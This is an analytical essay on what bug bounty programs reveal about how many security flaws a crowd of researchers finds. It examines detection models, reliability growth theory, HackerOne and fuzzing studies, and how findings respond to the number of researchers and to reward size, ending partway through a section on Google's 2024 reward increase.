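# Bug bounty programs as evidence of how much a crowd can find

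## What a bounty measures and the question put to it

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in its systems. Netscape ran an early one in 1995. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla now run their own programs, and other organisations use a bounty platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs programs for many clients. The outsiders are called researchers, whether they look for flaws full-time or for a few hours a week.

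Internal security teams and hired penetration testers, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, searched for vulnerabilities before bounties existed and still do much of that work. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) describes the weakness of relying on them alone: such teams are small and have limited expertise, while a public product may face many attackers who know different techniques. A bounty program brings in people with other skills, but they are still few compared with everyone who will use or attack the system over its lifetime. The practical question for anyone reading a program's results is what that larger population will find later.

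AI developers now face the same question. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) names Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have launched new programs as interest in bounties for AI safety has grown. Some programs pay for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI model give answers its safeguards should prevent. In these programs, a small paid crowd looks for jailbreaks in a model that millions of people will use.

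### How a program works

The organisation first sets a scope (the systems researchers may test and the kinds of flaw it will accept). It also publishes a table of rewards. In Google's programs, the table sorts flaws by tier, which roughly tracks the harm a flaw could do, and by category, such as remote code execution (running one's own code on someone else's machine). The table lists maximum rewards, and Google's reviewers decide the actual payment, with bonuses and penalties based on factors such as how exploitable the flaw is and how good the report is.

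Scope and rewards influence who takes part. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 researchers to rate what matters when choosing a program. They rated scope highest, ahead of the expected reward and the reward table. In separate interviews, 15 of 24 researchers preferred a wide scope because they expected a larger target to contain more flaws.

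A researcher who finds something sends in a report, and staff then check it. HackerOne's *Report States*, a guide to the platform's labels, describes the usual steps. A report is "new" until someone has validated it and "triaged" once it has gone to the client's engineers for repair. It may then be in "retesting" while the researcher verifies the fix, before it is marked "resolved". Many reports never reach "resolved". Staff close a report as "not applicable" if it contains no reproducible problem, as "informative" if it is true but requires no action, and as "duplicate" if the client already knew of the flaw. A report is valid if the organisation accepts that it describes a real flaw within the program's scope. Normally only one researcher gets paid for each flaw, so someone who independently finds it a week later earns nothing.

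Programs also differ in who may join. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* explains that every program on the platform starts as private, so only invited researchers can see it and reports remain confidential. HackerOne suggests that a client invite more than 100 researchers and receive ten reports before opening the program to everyone, and it warns that the volume of reports can then rise five- to tenfold. Opening the program enlarges the crowd without changing the system being tested. However, the increase is in reports, which can include duplicates and invalid submissions from newcomers as well as new flaws.

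Hack the Pentagon, a pilot that the US Department of Defense ran through HackerOne in April and May 2016, shows the whole process on a small scale. The United States Digital Service, a government technology unit, reports in *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* that about 1,400 people registered and 250 of them sent in at least one report. A Department of Defense document gives a total of 1,189 reports, the first of which arrived after 13 minutes. Of these, 138 described valid and unique flaws, all of which earlier penetration tests had missed. The pilot cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the researchers, so the average bounty was a little over $500 per flaw.

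### What the record holds and what it lacks

A bounty program's record contains valid reports, their dates and the payments. Large programs record more. Atefi and colleagues collected data from the issue trackers of Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome) and Firefox. The data included each flaw's severity, meaning the program's rating of the harm it could do, and the affected releases and components. They could also identify nearly every report as coming from an insider or an outsider. Their Chromium data alone covers more than 25,000 valid reports.

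Even these entries need some care. Duplicates, for example, include more than rediscoveries, which are independent second reports of the same flaw. HackerOne also applies the label to flaws that the client's own staff had already found, and to groups of reports that a single fix resolves. Mozilla sometimes opened a new, complete report of a flaw and marked the incomplete original as the duplicate. Atefi and colleagues had to remove such cases, along with repeat reports by the same person, before they could count rediscoveries.

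The number of flaws depends partly on how they are recorded. At Google, according to Wang and colleagues, one report can lead to several "product bugs" when reviewers pass its contents to different teams, most reports lead to none, and staff merge product bugs that share an underlying cause. The dates are also misleading because they mark when a report arrived. A flaw can take months to find, so a burst of reports in autumn may reflect work begun in spring.

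The larger difficulty is that nobody records how much time participants spend searching. In the Pentagon pilot, some 1,150 registered participants reported nothing. That is decent evidence that the remaining flaws were difficult to find if most of them searched hard for a month, but no evidence at all if most never started, and the published figures don't show which happened. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied programs on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* and could not estimate from public data how long researchers spend searching. Surveys help only a little. About four in five of the researchers who rated programs for Akgul and colleagues put their bounty work at under 20 hours a week, but these hours are self-reported and cover all the programs a person works on.

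Researchers also find flaws that they never report to the program. In *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), HackerOne's survey of its own community, half of the researchers had at some time chosen not to disclose a flaw. Of those, 27% said there was no reporting channel and another 27% said the company was unresponsive. Akgul and colleagues say the platforms' surveys appear to be marketing material that no one has independently verified, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Maillart and colleagues discuss the temptation to sell a flaw on the black market instead. In both cases, the program's record understates what the crowd found.

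### A model of detection

The relation between the size of a crowd and its findings is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose that a system contains a fixed set of flaws, and that one searcher, putting in a typical amount of effort, finds flaw i with probability pᵢ. A single searcher misses the flaw with probability 1 − pᵢ. If n searchers work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct flaws that the crowd finds is therefore

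F(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws found against the search effort spent, n. The curve always flattens, showing diminishing returns, because each new searcher can add only the flaws that everyone before has missed.

Consider a system with 10 easy flaws, each with p = 0.05, and 100 hard ones, each with p = 0.0005.

| Searchers | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Total | New finds per added searcher |
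|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 39.4 | 49.4 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 109.3 | 0.007 |

Fifty searchers find about 12 flaws, including nearly all the easy ones. The yield then falls from 0.23 to 0.04 new finds per added searcher, but 61 of the 110 flaws are still there after a thousand people have searched. The next nine thousand people find almost all of those, an average of 0.007 each. An organisation that saw the yield fall might well conclude, wrongly, that little remained.

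The number of finds alone would not have shown that many flaws remained. Fifty searchers would also find 12 flaws, on average, in a second system with 13 easy flaws and no hard ones. The next 950 searchers would find one more there, compared with about 38 in the first system. Early on, the systems differ in how often searchers find the same flaws. Among the first fifty searchers, most flaws in the second system have more than one finder, while the few hard flaws found in the first almost always have exactly one. Estimators of unseen flaws rely on this difference.

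One of the model's two simplifications that matter for bounties is that it assumes researchers search independently. In practice, they learn from each other. Of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 mentioned studying publicly disclosed reports, and one said everyone takes the attack from such a report and tries it on other programs. A thousand people who all try the same published attacks are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent searchers.

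The other simplification is that every searcher has the same chance of finding a given flaw. A probability of p = 0.0005 could mean that anyone has a small chance of finding the flaw, or that one person in 2,000 has the right background to spot it at once and the rest never would. For a crowd drawn at random, the expected number of finds is the same in both cases. For fifty invited specialists with similar training, it can be very different, because there may be nobody among them with the right background. Search power, meaning what a population of searchers can find, therefore depends on the searchers' variety as well as their number, skill, time and tools.

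### New testers as new conditions

The theory behind the role of variety is older than most bounty programs. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, published by Brady, Anderson and Ball in 1999, presents a theory of how software improves under testing. They consider a large program that testers run repeatedly, tracing each failure to its cause and fixing it. A bug is removed only if some test triggers it. From this they prove what they call a version of Murphy's law, that debugging removes only the minimum number of bugs needed for the program to pass its tests. Bugs outside the focus of those tests remain and can cause trouble when people start using the program differently.

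A flat discovery curve therefore reflects both the tester and the program. The authors report from their own experience in software development that a debugging team usually makes rapid progress but soon reaches diminishing returns. When another tester takes over the "tested" program, important bugs often turn up quite quickly. The new tester has different habits and knowledge and so chooses different inputs, which expose the software to new conditions. For the same reason, the authors advise companies to have different testers work in parallel, since each then finds bugs more frequently than when they work one after another.

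Maillart and colleagues apply this idea to bounty programs, treating each researcher as a separate environment in which different flaws show up. In their data, each researcher finds only a bounded number of flaws in any one program, while the program's total grows slightly faster than its number of researchers. They take the first result as a validation step for the theory. It does fit, but it could also arise because researchers often leave for newly launched programs where flaws are easier to find, a pattern Maillart and colleagues also show. Someone who stops after three finds to move to a more promising program leaves the same record as someone who has run out of ideas, and it is hard to tell the two apart without data on the hours they spent.

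### The one-over-time law

As a large system is tested, its failure rate falls roughly as k/t, where t is the number of tests and k is some constant. E. N. Adams first measured this in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Brady and colleagues wanted to explain why the decline is so much slower than the exponential one for a single bug. A bug that a random test triggers with probability E survives t tests with probability e^(−Et).

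The explanation is that a large system contains bugs with very different trigger rates. After t tests, the bugs with rates well above 1/t have mostly gone, and those with rates far below 1/t almost never cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs with rates near 1/t, and as testing continues this group keeps shifting towards rarer bugs. Suppose that the number of bugs with rates between ε and ε + dε is (k/ε)dε, which puts equally many bugs into every tenfold band of rates. The total failure rate after t tests is then

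∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t.

Under this law, a program needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing to reach a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours. The number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of t, by about 2.3k for every tenfold increase, so testing from hour 1,000 to hour 10,000 finds as many bugs as from hour 100 to hour 1,000. The detection model has the same form, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If flaws in a bounty program were spread in this way, each tenfold increase in the crowd would find the same number of new flaws, until the crowd had found all the flaws in the rarest band.

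Brady and colleagues find support in Adams's tables for the idea that real flaws are spread like this, but they read the tabulated quantity differently from Adams, and the match holds only for the rarer bugs. The law also requires a large number of bugs. A system with only a few improves exponentially, as it would with a single bug, so a program that tracks only its most severe flaws may have too few for the law to apply.

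In 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield reached a similar result by a shorter route in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. A fault with failure rate λ adds λe^(−λt) on average to the program's failure rate after time t, since it counts only if it has survived until then. This contribution is at most 1/(et), which it reaches when λ = 1/t. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), whatever the individual rates are. With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, that is at most about one failure every 27 hours. Many systems do better than this bound. For example, if the number of faults falls off exponentially with their failure rate, the program's failure rate eventually drops as 1/t².

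The derivation needs three assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others.
- The mix of inputs stays the same over time.
- Engineers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

Bounty programs violate the theory's third assumption, that each fault is corrected as soon as it causes a failure. Atefi and colleagues found that developers took 81 days on average to patch flaws in Chromium's stable releases. But slow repair weakens the theory only to a limited extent. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if each fault must cause d failures before someone corrects it, the ceiling on the failure rate is d times higher but still falls in inverse proportion to time.

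The second assumption is the critical one. When users start running a part of the program that has had effectively no testing time, the failure rate jumps. Bishop (2002) calculates how large the jump can be in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. In his example, a program has a common root and two branches of equal length, and testers send 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other. Users then split evenly between the two. The less-tested branch now runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. If the testers had split their runs evenly, a later shift towards either branch would not have changed the upper bound.

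In a bounty program, the researchers' habits take the place of test runs. If later researchers search in much the same way, the earlier record is a fair guide and the yield should continue to decline. If they have different habits, part of the search starts over, and the size of that part depends on which inputs the first crowd neglected. A list of valid reports, dates and payments contains almost no information about which inputs those were.

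## Measuring how findings grow with the number of researchers

Maillart and colleagues found a discovery curve in real bounty programs that doesn't flatten, whereas the detection model's curve always does. They used HackerOne's public pages to collect the amount and date of each reward paid by 35 programs from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016. The data exclude private programs and another 45 public programs that did not publish detailed information on their rewards.

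For each program, Maillart and colleagues counted the bounties, B, and the researchers, h. They assumed that B is proportional to h^α and estimated α by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the two counts. An exponent of 1 would mean that findings grow in proportion to the number of researchers, and an exponent below 1 would mean diminishing returns. Their estimate was 1.10, with an error of 0.03. At that exponent, twice as many researchers would produce about 2.14 times the findings, and ten times as many would produce about 12.6 times the findings. On these figures, people in a larger crowd find slightly more each than people in a smaller one.

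The authors conclude that enrolment determines a program's success and that researchers are complements, meaning that one person's work does not replace another's. They therefore criticise Uber for designing its 2016 program partly to select and hire the best participants. They advise programs to spend on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well. This advice holds only if the exponent measures how much extra people would add to the findings on a given system.

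### Returns to one researcher

In the same data, however, individual researchers rarely make many finds in one program. The share who reach a k-th find in a program falls as k^(−1.85). Of 1,000 researchers who have one find in a program, about 277 reach a second, 77 a fourth and 14 a tenth.

Later finds tend to pay more, so a researcher's cumulative reward grows as k^1.40. Maillart and colleagues multiply this by the frequency to get an expected payoff that falls as k^(−0.45), so at the tenth find it is about a third of what it was at the first. Across all programs together, the frequency falls only as k^(−1.05) and the expected payoff rises slowly, as k^0.19. A researcher therefore has good reason to spread the work over many programs. These payoffs do not include the cost of searching.

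The total can keep pace with the crowd despite the steep individual decline, because the decline is across each researcher's successive finds, while the total also depends on how many researchers there are. Adding up the series (1,000 first finds, 277 second finds and so on) gives about 1,810 finds for 1,000 successful researchers, or 1.8 each. A second thousand who follow the same pattern add another 1,810. The steep decline keeps the average per person low, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of researchers if newcomers make their first finds as easily as their predecessors did. They might, according to the theory of Brady and colleagues, because every new tester exposes a program to new conditions.

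Most of the decline described by the −1.85 exponent comes from the many researchers who stop after one or two finds, so it does not show a typical researcher running out of flaws. On the fitted curve, a researcher with one find has a 28% chance of making a second, and a researcher with ten has an 84% chance of making an eleventh. The model that Maillart and colleagues start from, in which each further find is a constant fraction as likely as the one before, would produce a much faster, exponential decline. A mixture of people with different skill and persistence would produce the slower decline of the fitted curve. This explanation is an inference from the published exponent, and it fits poorly with Maillart and colleagues' view that a person soon uses up their skills for a given program.

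Their other evidence for such a limit is an upper cut-off in the number of bounties one researcher earns from one program. The paper's text gives this cut-off as about 40 bounties, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 400. The smaller number looks more likely. If the fitted distribution held from the first find onwards, only about one successful researcher in 17,000 would pass 400 finds in a program, so a limit at that level would be very hard to observe.

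### Who counts as a researcher

The data consist of rewards, so they identify only the people who earned them. Maillart and colleagues describe h as the number of researchers "enrolled" in a program, but they mention no other source for that count. They probably counted people with at least one bounty, although they do not say so.

This would matter a great deal. Take the system with 10 easy and 100 hard flaws from the detection model, and suppose that the organisation pays only the first finder of each flaw. If everyone searches equally hard, the expected numbers are:

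| People who search | Flaws found | People paid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| 10,000 | 109.3 | 108.7 |

Between 50 and 1,000 searchers, findings grow with an exponent of 0.48 if everyone who searched is counted, and 0.95 if only the people paid are counted. Between 1,000 and 10,000 searchers, the exponents are 0.35 and 0.98. Returns in this system diminish severely, but this is almost invisible in the payment data. Maillart and colleagues report an extremely tight fit (R² above 0.98), which one would also expect if everyone counted has, by definition, earned at least one bounty.

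Data on rewards also leave out rediscoveries. If a hundred new researchers spent a month finding only flaws that others had already reported, they would add neither bounties nor researchers to the data. Such overlap would show that researchers can replace one another, so data that omit it cannot disprove the claim that they are complements.

Researchers studying open-source software have already disagreed over whom to count. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) compares the number of commits (saved changes to the code) in each five-day window with the number of developers who made them, across 164 projects. On average, commits grew as the number of developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as many commits. Scholtes and colleagues found the opposite in a sample of large projects.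 *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) compares the two approaches and attributes much of the disagreement to definitions.

Scholtes and colleagues defined the team as everyone who had contributed at least once in the previous 295 days. Commits per active developer fell in proportion to team size to the power −0.24. When they divided the same data by the whole team, including members who had contributed nothing that week, the exponent was −0.75, about three times as steep. That implies that total output grows only as team size to the power 0.25, so doubling the team adds about 19%. In a bounty program, inactive or unsuccessful members can make up most of the crowd, as they did in the Pentagon pilot.

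### Large programs and prolific researchers

Another problem is that the exponent comes from comparing 35 different programs. Nobody enlarged the crowd of any one program while keeping everything else the same. A large website with a wide scope contains more flaws than a small one and attracts more researchers. If flaws and researchers both grew in proportion to the size of the target, the fitted exponent would be close to 1 even if adding researchers to a program produced no extra findings.

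The paper itself contains some evidence of this. In a separate regression of monthly reports, Maillart and colleagues control for each organisation's web traffic rank, and programs at more popular organisations receive more reports. The number of flaws can also affect the number of researchers. If h counts paid researchers, a program full of easy flaws will have a higher h because more of its visitors will find a flaw and be paid for it.

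These arguments explain how an exponent near 1 could arise in programs with diminishing returns, but not why it came out slightly above 1. The distribution of finds among researchers may be part of the reason, though not in large groups. The share of researchers with more than x finds in a program falls roughly as x^(−1.63), a heavy tail in which a few people have very many finds. Sornette and colleagues show that such a tail can by itself make total output grow faster than the group, because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional contributor. In large groups, however, this happens only when the tail exponent is below 1; above 1, output grows in proportion to group size. The Apache Web Server project had a tail exponent of 0.92, so its most productive developers could have caused the effect there. The tail exponent for bounty programs is 1.63, so the tail would not have this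 effect in a large group of researchers.

Small groups can still give a misleading picture of how output grows with group size. *Artificial Increasing Returns to Scale and the Problem of Sampling from Lognormals* (2018) examines cities whose inhabitants have very unequal productivity and do not influence each other. Total output appears to grow faster than population until the sample is large enough for averages to stabilize, and the required sample size rises very quickly with inequality.

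For a rough estimate of this effect in bounties, suppose that finds per successful researcher follow the fitted distribution from the first find onwards, with an average of 2.2, and that researchers don't affect one another's finds. Ten researchers would then typically make about 18 finds in total, which is less than ten times the average because most groups of ten include nobody very prolific. A thousand researchers would typically make about 2,130, close to a thousand times the average. Comparing the two groups would give an exponent of about 1.04, or 1.03 if no researcher can pass 40 finds. Including programs with fewer than ten researchers would raise it slightly further.

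Unequal productivity could therefore account for roughly a third to a half of the exponent's excess over 1. The remainder is about twice the stated error, and differences between large and small programs could easily produce it. The exponent of 1.10 is good evidence that the number of bounties a program pays rises roughly in proportion to its number of successful researchers, but very weak evidence about how many new flaws a larger crowd would find in the same system.

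### More machines on the same program

Automated testing allows a cleaner measurement, because effort is easy to count. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two widely used fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated additional machines by dividing every time stamp in each run's log by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if a single fuzzer had produced inputs that many times faster. The results are optimistic because this method ignores any loss from coordinating separate machines.

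In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, the number of additional vulnerabilities the fuzzer found in a fixed time rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. Each doubling of the machines added about as many new finds as the previous doubling, so finding linearly more flaws required exponentially more machines. Adding machines was much more effective for finding the same flaws sooner. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer needed less than a minute to reproduce what one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

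Böhme and Falk give an example of what this means for defenders. Suppose Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month without finding anything new. It then rents 2.5 million machines, a hundred times as many, for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find at most five more.

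Their explanation uses the same formula as the detection model, with inputs in place of searchers. As the number of machines keeps doubling, the chance of finding any given flaw stays near zero for a long time, climbs over a few doublings and then stays near one. If the flaws have the spread of trigger rates that Brady and colleagues assumed, about the same number of flaws enter the climbing phase with each doubling, so the total found rises steadily. In simulations with 1,000 flaws, the line was nearly straight. This pattern does not hold if only one flaw remains or if all flaws are equally hard to find, because the chance of finding a flaw then rises almost in proportion to the number of machines until discovery becomes likely.

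Ten times the machines add a fixed number of flaws, while ten times the HackerOne researchers come with 12.6 times the bounties. These results are compatible because they relate different quantities:

- Böhme and Falk measure effort, including every input that found nothing. Maillart and colleagues count people, and probably only the successful ones.
- The fuzzing experiments keep the program, the time and the search method fixed. The HackerOne data compare programs of different sizes and ages, searched by people who each have their own methods.
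- The fuzzing curve counts flaws beyond those that one machine already finds, while the HackerOne exponent describes all bounties, from a program's first one onwards.

Predicting what a larger crowd will find in a system that a smaller crowd has already searched requires the kind of curve that Böhme and Falk measured, but such a curve is harder to apply to people, who are less alike than copies of one fuzzer. Security practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk similarly argued that a better fuzzer helps more than additional machines, and that a fuzzer that knows the grammar of valid inputs covers more code with a fraction of the computing. In the model, a new method changes the probabilities pᵢ themselves, so flaws that were nearly impossible to find can become easy to find.

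How findings grow also depends on whether searchers share what they learn. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers at once. The fuzzers covered far more code when they shared each useful input immediately than when each kept its own collection. Without sharing, these sophisticated fuzzers scaled hardly better than purely random ones. Bounty researchers share methods through published reports, which can have the same effect as sharing inputs, but they have a financial reason to keep an unreported flaw to themselves, so it is hard to say whether a human crowd is closer to the fuzzers that shared or to those that didn't.

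Even with identical searchers, the early part of a curve can be a poor guide to the rest. On LibXML2, a library that reads XML files, AFL's progress unexpectedly sped up at high numbers of machines. Runs extended to three months, equivalent to 2,880 machines for 45 minutes, showed two straight stretches with different slopes, and no one could have predicted the second from the first.

Logarithmic growth in findings is the more reasonable starting assumption for a larger crowd of similar people. A crowd with new skills or tools could find much more, but neither study measured how much more.

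### A few prolific researchers and many occasional ones

The effect of the number of researchers depends on how evenly the findings are spread among them. The exponent of 1.63 allows an estimate of this spread for a single program, if the distribution again holds from the first find onwards. About two-thirds of successful researchers would have exactly one find, together contributing 31% of the total. The 2.3% with ten or more finds would contribute about 27%. The largest share, some 42%, would come from people with between two and nine finds.

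Findings are more concentrated among a few researchers across a whole platform than within a single program, because a skilled researcher can repeat the same work in one program after another. The exponent for all programs together is −1.05. With that exponent and an assumed ceiling of 100 finds per person, 9% of successful researchers have ten or more finds and contribute about 60% of the total. The 60% is only a rough estimate, because the ceiling is arbitrary and a higher one would raise the share.

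Other platforms also have a wide base of researchers, with large differences between them. Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014), in *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program*, analysed 3.5 years of data from Wooyun, then the main disclosure site in China, where 3,254 researchers had submitted 16,446 reports, about five each. Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015) reports their conclusion that the community as a whole, rather than a few experts, plays the key role in discovery. Peters (2015), in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, reports that as the community grew, its reports covered more websites and a wider variety of flaw types.

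The range of targets matters when interpreting that result. *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) compared Wooyun with HackerOne and found large and growing communities on both. According to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, researchers on Wooyun could report a flaw in almost any organisation's website, whether or not the organisation had invited reports, and Wooyun covered about 70 times as many organisations as the 99 with public programs on HackerOne. When new researchers can choose fresh websites, reports can keep growing in step with the number of researchers, so this growth is weak evidence of how much a crowd would find in one system.

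*Open Bug Bounty*, another platform for web vulnerabilities, attracted many productive researchers, but there was a large gap in productivity between them. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) suggests that the gap probably comes from differences in knowledge and from automated tools. A count of reports per person cannot separate these two causes. Someone with rare knowledge may find flaws that nobody else in the crowd would, while someone with a good scanner may submit hundreds of reports of one common flaw on hundreds of sites, all of which anyone with the same scanner could have found.

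*Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) uses a later and much larger dataset from HackerOne. It covers 124,172 publicly listed vulnerabilities and 14,371 researchers from January 2014 to November 2021, an average of 8.6 vulnerabilities per researcher. But public listings are only around 20% of the vulnerabilities the platform manages. If the most prolific researchers do much of their work in private programs, which are selective about whom they invite, the public figures will understate those researchers' share of the findings.

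Because finds are concentrated among a few researchers, the results of small crowds are hard to predict. Based on the distribution for a single program, a group of fifty successful researchers has a 31% chance of including nobody who would reach ten finds. In a group of five hundred, that chance is practically zero. Two small programs of the same size can therefore produce very different totals by luck alone, and a poor result from one small crowd is weaker evidence about the system than the same result from several.

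### The data a sound estimate would need

Akgul and colleagues note that bounty studies have commonly used only data from the programs, such as reports and payments. Estimating how findings grow with the number of researchers would require data on everyone who searched, including those who found nothing, and on the hours they spent. Platforms already know who accepted an invitation or registered, and could ask participants to log their time.

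The estimate would also require data on rediscoveries, including the finder and date of each. Suppose that a second group of a hundred people finds 40 flaws, of which the first group had already reported 38. If only the 2 paid reports are counted, the second group seems barely able to find anything. Including the duplicates suggests that the group is competent and that most of the flaws within its reach were already known.

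The target should also stay the same, or the program should at least record each change to the software and scope. New code brings new flaws, which can keep the number of findings up while the original flaws run out.

The hardest requirement is that crowd sizes differ for reasons unrelated to the number of flaws. A platform could meet it by taking 40 private programs with similar targets, inviting 50 researchers to each program in a randomly chosen half and 500 to each of the rest, and keeping rewards and scope equal. If findings grew in proportion to the crowd, the larger crowds would find ten times as many distinct flaws. With an exponent of 0.5, they would find about three times as many. With logarithmic growth, the ratio would depend on how much the first 50 researchers had already found. Twenty programs in each group should be enough to tell a tenfold difference from a threefold one,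 even if a few prolific researchers add a lot of noise.

HackerOne's practice of opening private programs to the public is close to an experiment in adding researchers, but clients choose when to open, and they may do so because reports have slowed. Randomly delaying the opening for some clients would remove this problem with little disruption. The new researchers would still be searching a system that invited researchers had already searched, but that is the situation the experiment is meant to study.

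Finally, the estimate would need some description of the researchers' skills. Maillart and colleagues distinguish people who specialise in one program from those who look for one type of flaw across many programs. A lottery among a platform's existing members would measure what more people from the same pool can find, but extending the result to a different population would require knowing which specialisms the pool contained and which were missing.

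## Measuring how findings respond to reward size

An organisation that wants more findings can invite more people or raise its rewards. Higher rewards may attract new researchers, lead existing ones to work longer, or shift their attention to a different kind of flaw. Economists summarise this response as a price elasticity, which for bounties is the percentage change in the number of findings divided by the percentage change in the reward. If rewards rise by 50% and findings rise by 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

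Comparing high-paying programs with low-paying ones does not give the elasticity, because organisations set their rewards partly according to how hard their flaws are to find. A company whose easy flaws are gone may have to offer $5,000 to get any reports at all, while a new program gets twenty reports a month at $300. Comparing only these two programs would suggest that higher rewards reduce findings.

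Severity causes a similar problem within a single program. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson, 2020) gives average payments for the 3,000 most recently disclosed reports on HackerOne. Critical flaws earned $7,924, high-severity ones $2,610, medium ones $786 and low ones $225. A program's average payment therefore jumps in any month when someone happens to find a critical flaw, even if its reward table has not changed.

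Raw correlations are therefore weak and hard to interpret. When Walshe and Simpson plotted the number of reports in each program against its average bounty, the bounty accounted for only about 5% of the variation (R² = 0.0527). They also give a correlation coefficient of 0.02295, probably a misprint for 0.2295, which would match the R². They cite Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner's earlier study of browser bounties, in which Mozilla typically paid $3,000 for a serious flaw and received 63 reports a year for Firefox, while Google typically paid $1,000 and received 167. The two browsers had different code and different crowds, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if Mozilla had paid less.

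### HackerOne programs from 2014 to 2020

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a regression to estimate how the number of valid reports a program receives in a month varies with its bounty. They describe this as the first estimate of that elasticity in the academic literature. Their data came from HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020, which include private programs. The data cover over 50,000 valid reports and contain more than 3,800 observations, each for one program in one month. The regression held constant the company's industry, revenue and public profile, the program's age, the time it takes to resolve reports, and the number of new programs on the platform.

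A regression can mislead when the outcome also affects the supposed cause. Slow repairs might discourage researchers from submitting reports, but a large number of reports also slows repairs. Analysts can address this with an instrumental variable, which shifts the suspect factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. The analysis then uses only the part of the factor's variation that the instrument predicts. Sridhar and Ng used a program's resolution time three months earlier as the instrument for its current resolution time. For new programs, they used the number of data breaches reported in the United States over the previous nine months, since news of breaches may prompt companies to sign up.

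The paper has no instrumental variable for the bounty itself, so its reward estimate depends on ordinary statistical controls, and its more elaborate method does little to reduce bias in that estimate. The most demanding version gives each program its own baseline and compares months within the same program. This removes fixed differences between companies, but not changes in severity from month to month.

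The regression has the form

Y = a + b ln R + other factors,

where Y is the number of valid reports in a month and R is the bounty. A 1% rise in R adds about 0.01 × b reports, which is b/Y percent of the total, so the elasticity is b/Y. The estimate of b is 0.79 without the program baselines and 0.68 with them. The median program receives four valid reports a month, which gives an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.20. In practical terms, doubling the bounty would add about half a report a month.

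This elasticity applies only to a program of median size. The average across all program-months is about 13 reports, far above the median, and at that level the same coefficients give an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.06. The result also depends on using the logarithm of the bounty. When Sridhar and Ng entered the bounty in dollars as a robustness check, the coefficient implied an elasticity of about 0.09 at the median bounty of $367. With program baselines, it falls to about 0.03 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

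Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated the elasticity because they could not control for severity. Severe flaws take more work and earn more, so a month spent on them has high payments but few reports, which hides some of the reward's effect. They also could not control for scope, and this may push the estimate up. A company that adds products to its program and raises its rewards at the same time will receive more reports for both reasons.

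They conclude that researchers are largely motivated by things other than money, such as reputation and experience, and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from a program. This is convenient for HackerOne, where Ng worked, though that doesn't make it wrong. A low elasticity can also arise when researchers respond strongly to money and find that few flaws are within reach. The elasticity of findings is the product of two quantities:

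- how much search effort rises with the reward
- how much findings rise with search effort

In the example system with 10 easy and 100 hard flaws, findings grew with an exponent of 0.35 between 1,000 and 10,000 searchers. If effort had risen in proportion to the reward, the elasticity of findings with respect to reward would still have been only 0.35. Without data on hours, Sridhar and Ng's estimate cannot separate the response of effort to reward from the response of findings to effort.

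### Google's increase of July 2024

A sudden change in rewards on a known date is better evidence than gradual differences between programs. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum in the most sensitive tier went from $31,337 to $101,010. The increase also introduced a premium for more sensitive targets. Google had previously paid at most $31,337 for remote code execution, whether on an ordinary application or on one that would let an attacker take over Google accounts. It now paid up to $75,000 for the ordinary application.

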